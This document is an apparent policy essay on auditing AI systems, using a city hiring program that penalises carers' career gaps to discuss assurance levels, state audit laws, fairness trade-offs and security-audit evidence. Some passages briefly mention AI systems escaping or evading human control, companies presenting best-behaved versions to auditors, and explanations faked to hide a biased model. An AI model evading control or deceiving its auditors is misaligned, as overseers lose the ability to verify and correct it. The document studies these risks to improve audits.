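The reader of a certificate or SOC 2 report learns that an auditor was satisfied, but may find it hard to tell how much the auditor saw and how much the company simply asserted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit report carry one of four AI Assurance Levels. The paper covers frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Two of its many contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, and several others work for organisations that evaluate AI models.

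| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost and feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, from the outside, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews; usually a few weeks | Most of what the company states, including that it has no undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000; feasible, with early pilots done |
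| 2, moderate | Part of the inner workings; samples of logs and training data; safety documents, past incidents and staff from several departments; months | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more; feasible by mid-2026 with investment |
| 3, high | All models in full, any decision or process, and continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps several million dollars a year; early 2027 at best |
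| 4, very high | All of this plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by separate teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | Perhaps several million dollars a year; late 2027 at best |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits.

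The level affects what an auditor can honestly write. After three weeks at level 1, the auditor can report finding no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor can state that it repeated the company's own tests and that staff followed the release procedure. At level 3, it could rule out secret training runs above an agreed size. At level 4, it could confirm that the company kept to its limits, and this finding would be reliable even if the company had tried to cheat. Accountants make a similar distinction. When they give limited assurance, they usually write that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem. They state a positive opinion when they give reasonable assurance, which METR received in its own SOC 2 report.

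The proposed report also includes what the auditor left out and why, any reservations, the reasoning and the recommended repairs. The board, and sometimes regulators, get the full text. The public gets a summary, ideally with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. Even this summary would give a rejected applicant more than they can usually expect from a SOC 2 report.

A higher level would help the city's carers only up to a point, because the levels mostly measure how hard it would be to mislead the auditor. Someone with level 1 access could discover the penalty for career gaps in a few days by sending the charity's 90 pairs of applications, while an auditor with level 4 access could spend years inside the supplier and miss it if nobody thought to ask about carers. The deeper access would be useful for other questions, such as whether the supplier had known about the penalty all along.

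It would also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. The supplier could submit its best-behaved version for testing and sell the city another. Each part could also pass its own test while the assembled product did harm. A language model might summarise CVs accurately, and a scoring formula might rank the summaries consistently, but carers would lose out if the summaries always began with the date of the last job. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its systems, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. A certifier who uses ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, starts with the organisation and may never test the product.

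### When a finding expires

AI products change so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. The certificate would also specify which changes require another review. When one occurs, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor completes that review.

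For the city, a finding might read: "In version 4.2, with the gap calculation off and the cut-off at 60 points, applications with a two-year gap advance as often as matched applications without one." The finding would lapse if the supplier switched language models. It would also lapse if the city raised the cut-off to 70, even if the supplier changed nothing.

Some things need checking more often than others, so the proposal is to review governance and safety culture thoroughly once or twice a year, hold an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor behaviour that can shift from one day to the next. Aviation and security certification offer precedents. An aviation company must seek an amendment to its approval if its activities change so that it no longer meets the requirements, and an organisation with a security certificate must keep its controls working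 between audits.

Nobody has settled how much a model's behaviour may change before the change counts as material and the certificate lapses. Financial auditors, by contrast, have thresholds for deciding when an error is large enough to matter. If every bug fix counts as a material change, the supplier will be paying for reviews all year. A looser rule could allow an update to bring back the penalty for career gaps while the certificate stays valid.

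### Which harms the auditor looks for

The four levels describe the depth of an audit. Its breadth, in the same proposal, is four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse** includes cyberattacks and weapons, but also fraud, disinformation and sexual images made without consent.
- **Unintended behaviour** covers accidents, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files, and systems that escape human control.
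- **Information security** is about theft of models or data, and sabotage.
- **Emergent social phenomena** are harms that arise from people's dealings with AI, such as addiction, emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

Only the last category is plainly social, though misuse also has an ethical side. Discrimination is not among the examples for any of the four categories. A model's bias could perhaps count as unintended behaviour if it caused enough harm.

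Brundage and colleagues compared the categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that they covered all incidents except those without frontier AI and those without very significant harm. The hiring program could fall under both exceptions, since it may not use a frontier model and a single rejection looks minor. They also leave out companies that only build on someone else's model, as the supplier probably does, and expect separate audits for particular industries to cover them.

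The scheme also deliberately leaves out structural risks, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI, or the transformation of the economy. Brundage and colleagues don't object to auditing these risks, but they designed the scheme around harms traceable to a company's action or inaction. It also doesn't cover whether to screen applicants by machine at all, or whether an employer is entitled to prefer applicants without career gaps, though both questions matter to the city.

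According to the paper, even within the four categories, there are no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The social category has the weakest coverage. Company policies and the EU's code of practice cover it partially, and the California and New York laws on frontier models don't cover it at all.

### Who must hire an auditor, and from when

Demand for auditors is emerging. At the end of 2025, outside assessment of frontier AI was voluntary. According to Brundage and colleagues, most of it involved a few developers, usually under confidential contracts negotiated case by case.

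Illinois has since made audits compulsory for large developers, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York already had safety and reporting duties for large developers, but neither required a yearly independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with affiliated companies, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first reaches that size, whichever is later. Money is hardly an obstacle for such a company, since even $600,000, the upper estimate for a level 1 audit, is 0.12% of $500 million.

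The auditor has to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk. The main rule requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes the framework and sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous, much as METR wrote its own controls for its SOC 2 report. A company with lenient thresholds could therefore pass by keeping to them.

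The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must explain any material deviations, assess internal controls, describe the method and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the result.

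A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harm from a hiring program would not qualify, even if the program rejected every carer in Illinois.

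California began with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider the auditor's technical expertise, its methods and its independence from the companies it assesses. It must also decide when to suspend or remove an organisation. Each organisation will report on its standards and methods every year.

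No company has to hire an independent verifier, but the law offers a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Fathom as the bill's sponsor, and a member of Fathom also contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues.

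The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. "Covered" is SB 813's term for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other tie would probably impair their judgement. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules under certain conditions, because they already answer to their own board.

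As written, California's laws are broader than Illinois's. SB 813 refers to "the risks posed by an AI system or model" without limiting them to catastrophes, and it could cover an audit of a hiring program if state law required controls against discrimination. But the emphasis is on safety. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a framework for assessing "potential safety risks". The working groups that help choose the standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate".

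### A profession that does not exist yet

All of this assumes there are auditors to hire. Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in the accounting magazine CPA Practice Advisor, objected that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The objection is fair, and supporters of auditing largely accept it. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and few looked at how a company was run. Many people with the right expertise own shares in the companies that need auditing.

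A shortage of people may be the easier problem to solve by 2028. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors in tiers, recruiting from universities and forming teams that might pair a large professional firm with specialists who test models. Illinois allows such teams by letting auditors contract with technical experts instead of employing them.

The shortage of methods is harder to fix. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but general auditing standards don't cover how to tell whether a model is dangerous. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge. Evaluators still struggle to build tests that measure what they intend to measure, and there is little agreement about the key risks. Brundage and colleagues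 warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners.

The city's program would be easier to audit than a frontier model. Social scientists have used matched job applications to test for hiring discrimination for decades, and New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since 2023. But the Illinois law creates work mainly for people who can judge the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and California doesn't require the supplier to hire an auditor.

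## Where does the comparison with security hold, and where does it fail?

No law requires the supplier to hire an auditor, but the supplier could follow the example of computer security and hire one anyway. Cybersecurity audits are now normal for companies, and responsibility for them reaches the board of directors. In an opinion piece, Hosanagar, who teaches at the Wharton business school, recommends similar audits for AI that makes socially or financially important decisions, carried out by people with "a hacker's mentality". How much the city could learn from such an audit depends on how closely unfair treatment resembles a security breach.

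### What the two fields share

Neither field can show that a whole system is free of faults. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes an asymmetry in which observation can show that a computer is insecure but not that it is secure. The charity's 90 pairs of applications can likewise prove that the hiring program penalises career gaps, but a clean result would give the city no evidence about how the program treats foreign degrees.

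Security now has a partial exception. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The proofs rule out memory errors on any input of up to 64 megabytes, according to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Such proofs are possible because a memory error can be defined exactly. A few ethical properties can be defined just as exactly. If the supplier used a simple scoring formula, it could prove that changing only the length of a gap never changes the score, but nobody could define "treats applicants well" precisely enough to prove it.

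Since some faults will remain, both fields have to keep looking for failures after release. In 2026, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails for chatbots and similar systems can withstand every prompt an attacker might write. Vassilev recommends a constant search for new attacks, regular updates, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The hiring program also needs repeated checks because the applicants and the jobs change.

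The history of security audits is also encouraging. Galinkin notes that companies get audited even though security has competing theories and standards. *Enhancing AI Accountability*, from the software trade association BSA, adds that American companies mostly get audited voluntarily. Customers ask for SOC 2 reports or ISO 27001 certificates, and some states give legal protection to companies that follow such standards.

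BSA, however, opposes compulsory outside audits of AI until there are agreed international standards. Its members would have to pay for those audits, but its point about standards is fair. Security auditors had a few widely accepted documents to work from and professional bodies to license them, even though security experts may disagree about a lot. Part of this gap closed in 2025, when ISO published its rules for AI certifiers, which were still a draft when BSA wrote, but those rules don't settle questions such as how a hiring program should treat a carer.

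### Does everyone agree when the system is broken?

Berendt, who proposed ethics pen-testing, also raised the most serious objection to it. Security testers and their clients agree on the main goal and can tell when security has failed, but an ethics tester may call a system broken because it violates a goal that the designer never accepted. If a thief copies the applicants' files, the supplier, the city and the applicants will all agree that security has failed. If the program rejects every carer, the charity will call that a failure, while a manager who wants recent experience may think the program is working correctly.

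Berendt had also heard from colleagues that designers would see the testers as nagging and feel that their good intentions were under attack. The suggested remedy is for designers to treat ethical quality as a professional matter, like engineering quality. That might make some designers feel less attacked, but the manager and the charity would still disagree.

Security experts agree less than this contrast suggests. In June 2009 Bruce Schneier, a prominent expert, endorsed a proposal that websites should stop hiding passwords as people type them. After a week of furious argument online, he wrote, "So was I wrong? Maybe. Okay, probably". *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a set of lecture slides by the same Microsoft researcher (Herley, 2016), describes the episode. The slides also include a calculation that someone who followed the standard advice to use a strong, random and different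 password for each account would, with 100 accounts, have to memorise the equivalent of 1,361 digits of pi.

According to Herley, such advice persists because nobody can refute it. If no observation can show that a system is secure without a precaution, none can show that the precaution is unnecessary. Lists of required controls therefore grow more easily than they shrink. Ethics checklists probably have the same tendency, since nobody can prove that a question about future generations, for example, was unnecessary.

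Some security faults are also hard to recognise. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks unwritten rules for how it should work. These faults rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. For instance, the city's website might let applicants open each other's files by changing a number in the web address. Nothing crashes, so a tester can recognise the fault only by knowing that the files should be private.

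But most of these arguments are about how to reach a shared goal. Schneier and the critics all wanted to keep thieves out of people's accounts, and once a tester explains the problem with the web address, hardly anyone will defend it. The manager and the charity, by contrast, disagree about what the program is for.

The best reply to Berendt's objection is that somebody with the authority to settle the disagreement can do so before the auditor arrives. A legislature could forbid employers to penalise time spent caring for a relative. The city council could hear from carers and managers and decide that a gap of up to five years must not lower anyone's score. The auditor would then have a criterion as definite as most of those in a SOC 2 report. If nobody has decided, the auditor can still report that the program rejects 208 people a month because of gaps and explain why the charity objects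 and the manager does not, which would tell the city more than a pass or a fail.

### When two kinds of fairness exclude each other

Writing down exact criteria creates a further problem, because some of them conflict. Suppose the supplier removes the penalty for gaps and adds a prediction of who would leave the job within a year. The program rejects everyone it flags as a likely leaver. In this invented example, applicants under 30 leave more often than older ones, and 1,000 people from each age group apply:

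| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave within a year | 500 | 200 |
| Would stay | 500 | 800 |
| Leavers the program flags | 400 | 160 |
| Stayers the program flags by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Share of leavers the program misses | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Share of stayers the program rejects | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

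The supplier can point out that a flag is equally reliable at any age. A young applicant who would have stayed can reply, also correctly, that the program is four times as likely to reject them as an older applicant who would have stayed. An auditor who calculated the impact ratio would get a third result, 0.63, because the program lets through 50% of the younger group and 80% of the older one.

The supplier can't solve this with better engineering alone. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that four quantities are tied together in each group:

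FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group that would leave within a year.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would leave.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of leavers the program fails to flag.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of stayers the program flags by mistake.

The equation multiplies three factors to give the false positive rate, which is the number of mistaken flags per stayer. The first factor is the number of leavers per stayer in the group. The second is the number of mistaken flags per correct flag, here 0.2/0.8, or one for every four. The third is the share of leavers the program catches.

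The FPR is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the younger group and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the older group. The second and third factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates. As long as the base rates differ, a program that wrongly flags anyone can't have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups.

The supplier could equalise the false positive rates, but only by giving up something else. It could flag 120 more older applicants who would have stayed, which would raise the older group's rate to 20%. Only half of the flags on older applicants would then be correct, and no young applicant would be better off. Or it could lower the young group's rate to 5% by flagging far fewer young applicants. If 80% of those flags still had to be correct, the program could catch only 100 of the 500 young leavers instead of 400.

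Chouldechova worked this out because of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. COMPAS's developer replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups. In the data, which came from one Florida county, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPV and FNR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants (51/49 divided by 39/61). COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which widened the difference.

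Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They started from three reasonable demands:

- A score should mean the same thing in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to be leavers.
- Leavers should get the same average score in each group.
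- Stayers should also get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so the city would face the same conflict if its own staff estimated who was likely to leave.

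Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend which demand should give way. Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, so there are also more than three candidates. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". An auditor can fill in every row of the table, but no further test will show which row the city should equalise.

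The city can still get a useful audit if it makes that choice first. It might decide that the program must not reject more than 10% of the stayers in any age group, then ask the auditor to test whether it meets that limit and publish the other rows beside the result. The city never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have stayed, so for a trial period it would have to ignore the program's flags when hiring and see who left.

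A good auditor would also ask why the base rates differ. Perhaps the city gives its youngest employees all the night shifts. If it shared those shifts out and both groups then left at the same rate, the conflict would disappear. In that case, changing the rota would achieve more than adjusting the program.

### Who attacks, and who loses?

Security testers imagine an intelligent opponent who looks for the one opening they missed. Vassilev's aim for AI security is to make finding an opening take more resources than attackers have. That aim doesn't apply to the carers' case, where nobody is attacking and the program rejects carers while everyone uses it as intended.

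Part of the ethics auditor's work is easier because there is no attacker. Suppose the supplier repairs the program, and the auditor then submits 90 randomly chosen pairs of applications and finds no difference in the results within any pair. If gaps still changed the result in 3.3% of such pairs, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true share is below 3.3%. A security auditor can't use the same calculation to rule out a successful attack, because attackers look for weaknesses instead of choosing inputs at random.

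The ethics auditor may still have an opponent, the supplier, which knows the product best and could lose a contract. Galinkin cites experiments in which a developer fooled popular methods for explaining a model's decisions, so that they gave harmless-looking explanations for a biased model. An auditor should therefore submit unannounced test applications through the live website rather than rely on the supplier's account of what the program considers.

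The two fields also differ in who a failure harms. A break-in harms the people whose data is stolen, but the company also has to restore its systems and face angry customers, so it has its own reasons to prevent another one. When the program rejects carers, the city saves time and the carers lose the chance of a job. At ten minutes per application, a member of staff would need about 35 hours a month to read the 208 rejected for gaps. The city would pay for those hours, while most of the benefit would go to the applicants. The city would also gain some good employees, but it currently has no way of noticing that it is missing them.

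Galinkin assumes that organisations want to find and repair harm. This is reasonable for a company that fears attackers, but much less so for one whose customers are satisfied with its AI system's harmful behaviour. Hosanagar answers that AI failures also expose companies to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. But these risks depend on someone outside the company discovering the harm, which is difficult when, for example, a rejection e-mail seldom includes the reason.

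Law can move some of the loss back to the company. According to *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023), courts often don't recognise the harms algorithms cause as grounds for a case. The paper suggests that a law requiring impact assessments should also let members of the public contest both the company's documents and the regulator's judgement in court. The carers' charity could then challenge an assessment that left out employment gaps, and the supplier would have a financial reason to consider those gaps beforehand.

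### Can anyone repair and catalogue the fault?

Anthropic's project found a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library, that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. OpenNET lists the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-56132. Companies that use libexpat can install a corrected version, and hardly any would want to keep the old one.

Removing the penalty for gaps could be just as easy. Galinkin also assumes that people can resolve a harm if they take enough care. That holds for this kind of fault, but not for predicting who will leave, where every repair to one measure of fairness makes another worse. Galinkin recognises that some cases may require rethinking whether a safe and fair system is feasible at all. People already harmed are a separate difficulty. Galinkin's example is teenagers to whom social media promoted eating disorders, and whom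 the companies are unlikely to compensate.

Some security faults are also hard to repair. Vassilev doubts that patching a large language model can keep it safe, because attackers have endless ways to hide a harmful request in ordinary language. How easily a fault can be repaired depends mainly on whether it is in conventional software, which engineers can often correct line by line, or in an AI model, which they can't correct that way.

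A catalogue of ethical faults is harder to build than one of security flaws, both because of the reporting problems that Cattell and colleagues described and because whether a behaviour is a fault can depend on where the system is used. The overflow in libexpat is a fault wherever the library runs, though it may matter more in some places than in others. A penalty for career gaps is hard to defend when a city hires office clerks, but it may be sensible when a hospital hires a surgeon, if someone who hasn't operated for five years needs retraining. The catalogue could record only the behaviour, for example "version 4.2 rejects all applicants with a gap of more than six months", and leave each employer or regulator to decide whether it was acceptable. A severity score, which is a large part of what makes a security catalogue convenient, would be much harder to agree on.

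### What if the audit measures the wrong thing?

Both the city and the auditor rely on measurements such as the impact ratio. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that such measurements never capture harm directly. They define a harm as what happens to a person, and an "impact" as a stand-in for harm that an organisation can measure and act on. The assessment procedure partly creates the impact, since someone has to decide what to count. An environmental assessment, for example, estimates how much a project will pollute a river compared with what would happen without it, but doesn't measure the illnesses, the spoiled crops or the loss of a place to swim.

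Metcalf and colleagues accept that impacts are real, but argue that an assessment can be correct by its own rules and still miss what matters most. Their starkest example is the human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar. The consultants followed the international list of human rights and found that Facebook might affect the right to security by failing to remove accounts that incited violence. Some 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh in a conflict in which critics accused Facebook of playing a key part, but Metcalf and colleagues say the report did not mention this refugee crisis. Facebook did remove accounts linked to Myanmar's military, partly because of the report and partly because of public pressure.

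Their other case is a program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps officials decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Experts had audited it repeatedly. The program predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks pointed out that these outcomes record what neighbours and officials do, which is not the same as abuse. If officials have treated some families more harshly than others, the program will predict that they will do so again. An auditor who tested the program against the same records would overestimate how accurately it predicts abuse.

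Metcalf and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "assessor's regress". To know whether its assessment is adequate, the city must know what harms the program could cause, but it learns what those harms are by doing an assessment. They doubt that tools from computer science, such as penetration testing and error rates, can break this circle. Such tools are essential for describing how a system performs, but they detect only what somebody has built them to detect. The impact ratio, for instance, does not count carers who give up applying, and it rises to 0.90 if they do.

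Security has a milder form of the same problem. An auditor who counts late training records is also measuring a proxy, since a missing signature doesn't itself harm customers. But if stolen files turn up for sale, the company learns that its controls failed, whatever the audit concluded. Rejected carers, however, see only their own rejections, so a mistaken assessment of the hiring program could go uncorrected for years.

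Metcalf and colleagues propose an institutional solution. The assessor should have to defend its choice of measurements before a body that can order changes, and people affected by the system should help decide what counts as an impact. The same researchers explain why in another paper, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues), where they call the choice of measurements "an ethical choice" that puts some people's concerns ahead of others'.

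Two cases aren't enough to show that such a panel would find more harm than a good auditor working alone. The argument is persuasive for the city, though, because a carer on the panel would probably ask about gaps at the first meeting. The panel would still have to stop looking for harms at some point, and it could miss harm to former prisoners if it included none.

### Should the auditor question the product's purpose?

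A security auditor normally takes the purpose of a system as given. The auditor of METR's platform, for example, checked whether METR protected it and had no reason to ask whether anyone should be testing AI models. In an ethical assessment, the harm may start with the system's purpose.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) gives the example of a program that American health systems bought to find patients who needed extra care. The program predicted each patient's future costs, because cost data were easy to get. Less money had been spent on black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Researchers calculated in 2019 that a closer measure of need would have raised the share of black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program could still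 have done well in an audit of how accurately it predicted costs.

Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that such an audit can lend its authority to a political choice that nobody examined. They want every audit of an important system to answer four questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract?
- Who benefits, and who bears the errors?
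- Who can contest a decision?

The third question covers burdens that a system shifts onto other people. If the city saves staff time but each rejected applicant spends an afternoon on an appeal, the auditor should count both.

Parts of this proposal already exist. UNESCO's form requires officials to justify using AI, and under NIST's framework for managing AI risks, organisations should decide whether a system is appropriate at all. But Ragnedda and Ruiu say that these frameworks are often voluntary or limited to certain systems, and that some don't specify who has the authority to challenge a system's purpose. They would add their questions to existing assessments and purchasing reviews instead of creating a new agency.

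An auditor can establish facts about a program's purpose without ruling on whether that purpose is acceptable. One could object to such a ruling because auditors are not elected, and an accountant or a software tester has no special right to decide whether a city may screen applicants by machine. A supplier could also reasonably refuse to pay for an auditor's views on employment policy. The city's program predicts whom managers used to hire, probably because those records were available, as the cost data were for the health systems. The auditor can report this, find out who approved it, and check whether anyone considered another goal.

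The auditor can even measure the effect of the choice of goal, as the researchers did for the health program. The supplier could score the same 1,000 applications once by similarity to past employees and once by the skills the job requires. If the second method advanced 60 of the 208 people with gaps and the first advanced none, the city council would know how many of them its choice of goal was excluding. It would then be up to the council to decide, in public, which kind of employee the city wants.

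## Do cybersecurity audits reduce breaches?

People who want to audit AI the way companies audit computer security assume that security audits lead to fewer break-ins. An audit can prevent a break-in only if it leads the company to add a control or run an existing one better, and that control then stops an attack that would have succeeded. Researchers know a fair amount about what controls do, but much less about whether audits improve them.

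Suppose the city's supplier gets a clean SOC 2 report and has no breach in the following year. The auditor may have noticed that former employees could still log in, and the supplier may then have closed their accounts. But the supplier may have closed them long before the audit, or perhaps nobody tried to break in. The city sees the same report and the same year without a breach in each case, so it can't tell whether the audit made a difference.

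### Which controls go with fewer breaches?

Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) gathered 18 field studies, seven from academia and eleven from industry, mostly insurers and security companies. Each had to relate security measures at real organisations to an outcome that mattered to them, such as an insurance claim. The studies contained 128 variables, but their measures differed too much to compare effect sizes directly, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

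The security measure most consistently linked to fewer breaches was reducing the "attack surface", the number of ways an intruder can get in, for example by closing network connections that nobody needs. Installing security updates quickly came next. Customers of the insurer Coalition with a single unrepaired critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim.

Multi-factor authentication shows why such rankings need care. It requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft found that it cut the risk of a takeover by 99% among accounts on its own system. Google found that prompts on the user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication came last. Organisations that had it were 1.44 times less likely to make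 a claim, while those that had "hardened" their systems were 5.58 times less likely.

Woods and Seymour suspect that multi-factor authentication loses some of its protection when a company rolls it out to everyone. A firm might require it for e-mail but forget an old remote-access account that a contractor uses, and still truthfully answer yes when asked whether it has multi-factor authentication. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Marsh also asked three more detailed questions about how firms used the control, and it still came last when Marsh combined the answers. Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers than the average e-mail user. Marsh looked at one control at a time, so other differences between the firms could distort the result.

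Woods and Seymour conclude from the 18 studies that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Administrators have to keep patching quickly, for instance. An auditor who only checks that a control exists could therefore miss most of what protects the company. The hiring program has the same problem, since a rule that a person reviews every rejection achieves little if the reviewer spends ten seconds on each.

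They also doubt that laws requiring particular controls would reduce risk. A rule to patch every vulnerability within a certain number of days would waste effort, because attackers never exploit about 95% of them. They think the American government probably did more good by paying for the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and a list of those that attackers are already using.

Most of this evidence is correlational. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%, so a company with few incidents may just be small. The industry reports often leave out details of their methods, and their publishers may have something to sell, but Woods and Seymour find it reassuring that the reports mostly favour routine maintenance that any competent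 IT team can do without buying a product.

A control can also be a sign of a careful company. The security firms Arete and Cyentia found that ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of cases, and those without it in 81%. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore locked files, so the most likely explanation is that companies with it had also prepared better in other ways. Certified companies could have fewer breaches for the same reason, even if certification doesn't prevent any. Woods and Seymour group their results under nine headings, none of which is audits or certification.

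### An attempt to separate cause from coincidence

Comparisons between companies can also make security look harmful, because companies often buy it after an attack, and those that attract attackers buy more of it. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using a survey that the Israeli state required firms to answer in 2020–21. Firms reported which of 20 security measures they had and whether they had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past twelve months.

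The researchers singled out six basic measures: strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. In a simple comparison that adjusted for factors such as size and industry, firms with all six were 9.5 percentage points *more* likely to report an attack.

Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes firms more likely to adopt security measures and affects attacks only through those measures. Their variable was whether a firm said it had fully implemented government guidance issued in June 2017. A firm that followed the guidance had probably put its measures in place before the twelve months the survey asked about. Of the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, 384 said they had implemented it fully.

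After adjustment, the firms that had followed the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six measures and, judging from the published figures, about 5.8 points less likely to report an attack. If the six measures are the only reason for that difference, having them lowers the probability of an attack by 5.8 ÷ 15.4, or about 38 points. For large firms with high revenues that sell online and use cloud services, the probability would fall from 80% to 42%.

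That is a large effect to derive from a gap of 5.8 points, and the estimate is correspondingly uncertain. Its p-value is 0.09, above the customary limit of 0.05, and a 95% confidence interval would run from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5.

The division also relies on an assumption that may be wrong. Gandal and colleagues treat a firm's answer about the guidance as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance affects attacks only through security measures. But a firm that takes a guide of more than 140 pages seriously may also have staff who are slower to click on suspicious links. The estimated effect of the six measures would then be too high, because it would include the effect of the staff's caution. The researchers worry instead that some firms adopted the guidance because of an attack, which would make their estimate too low.

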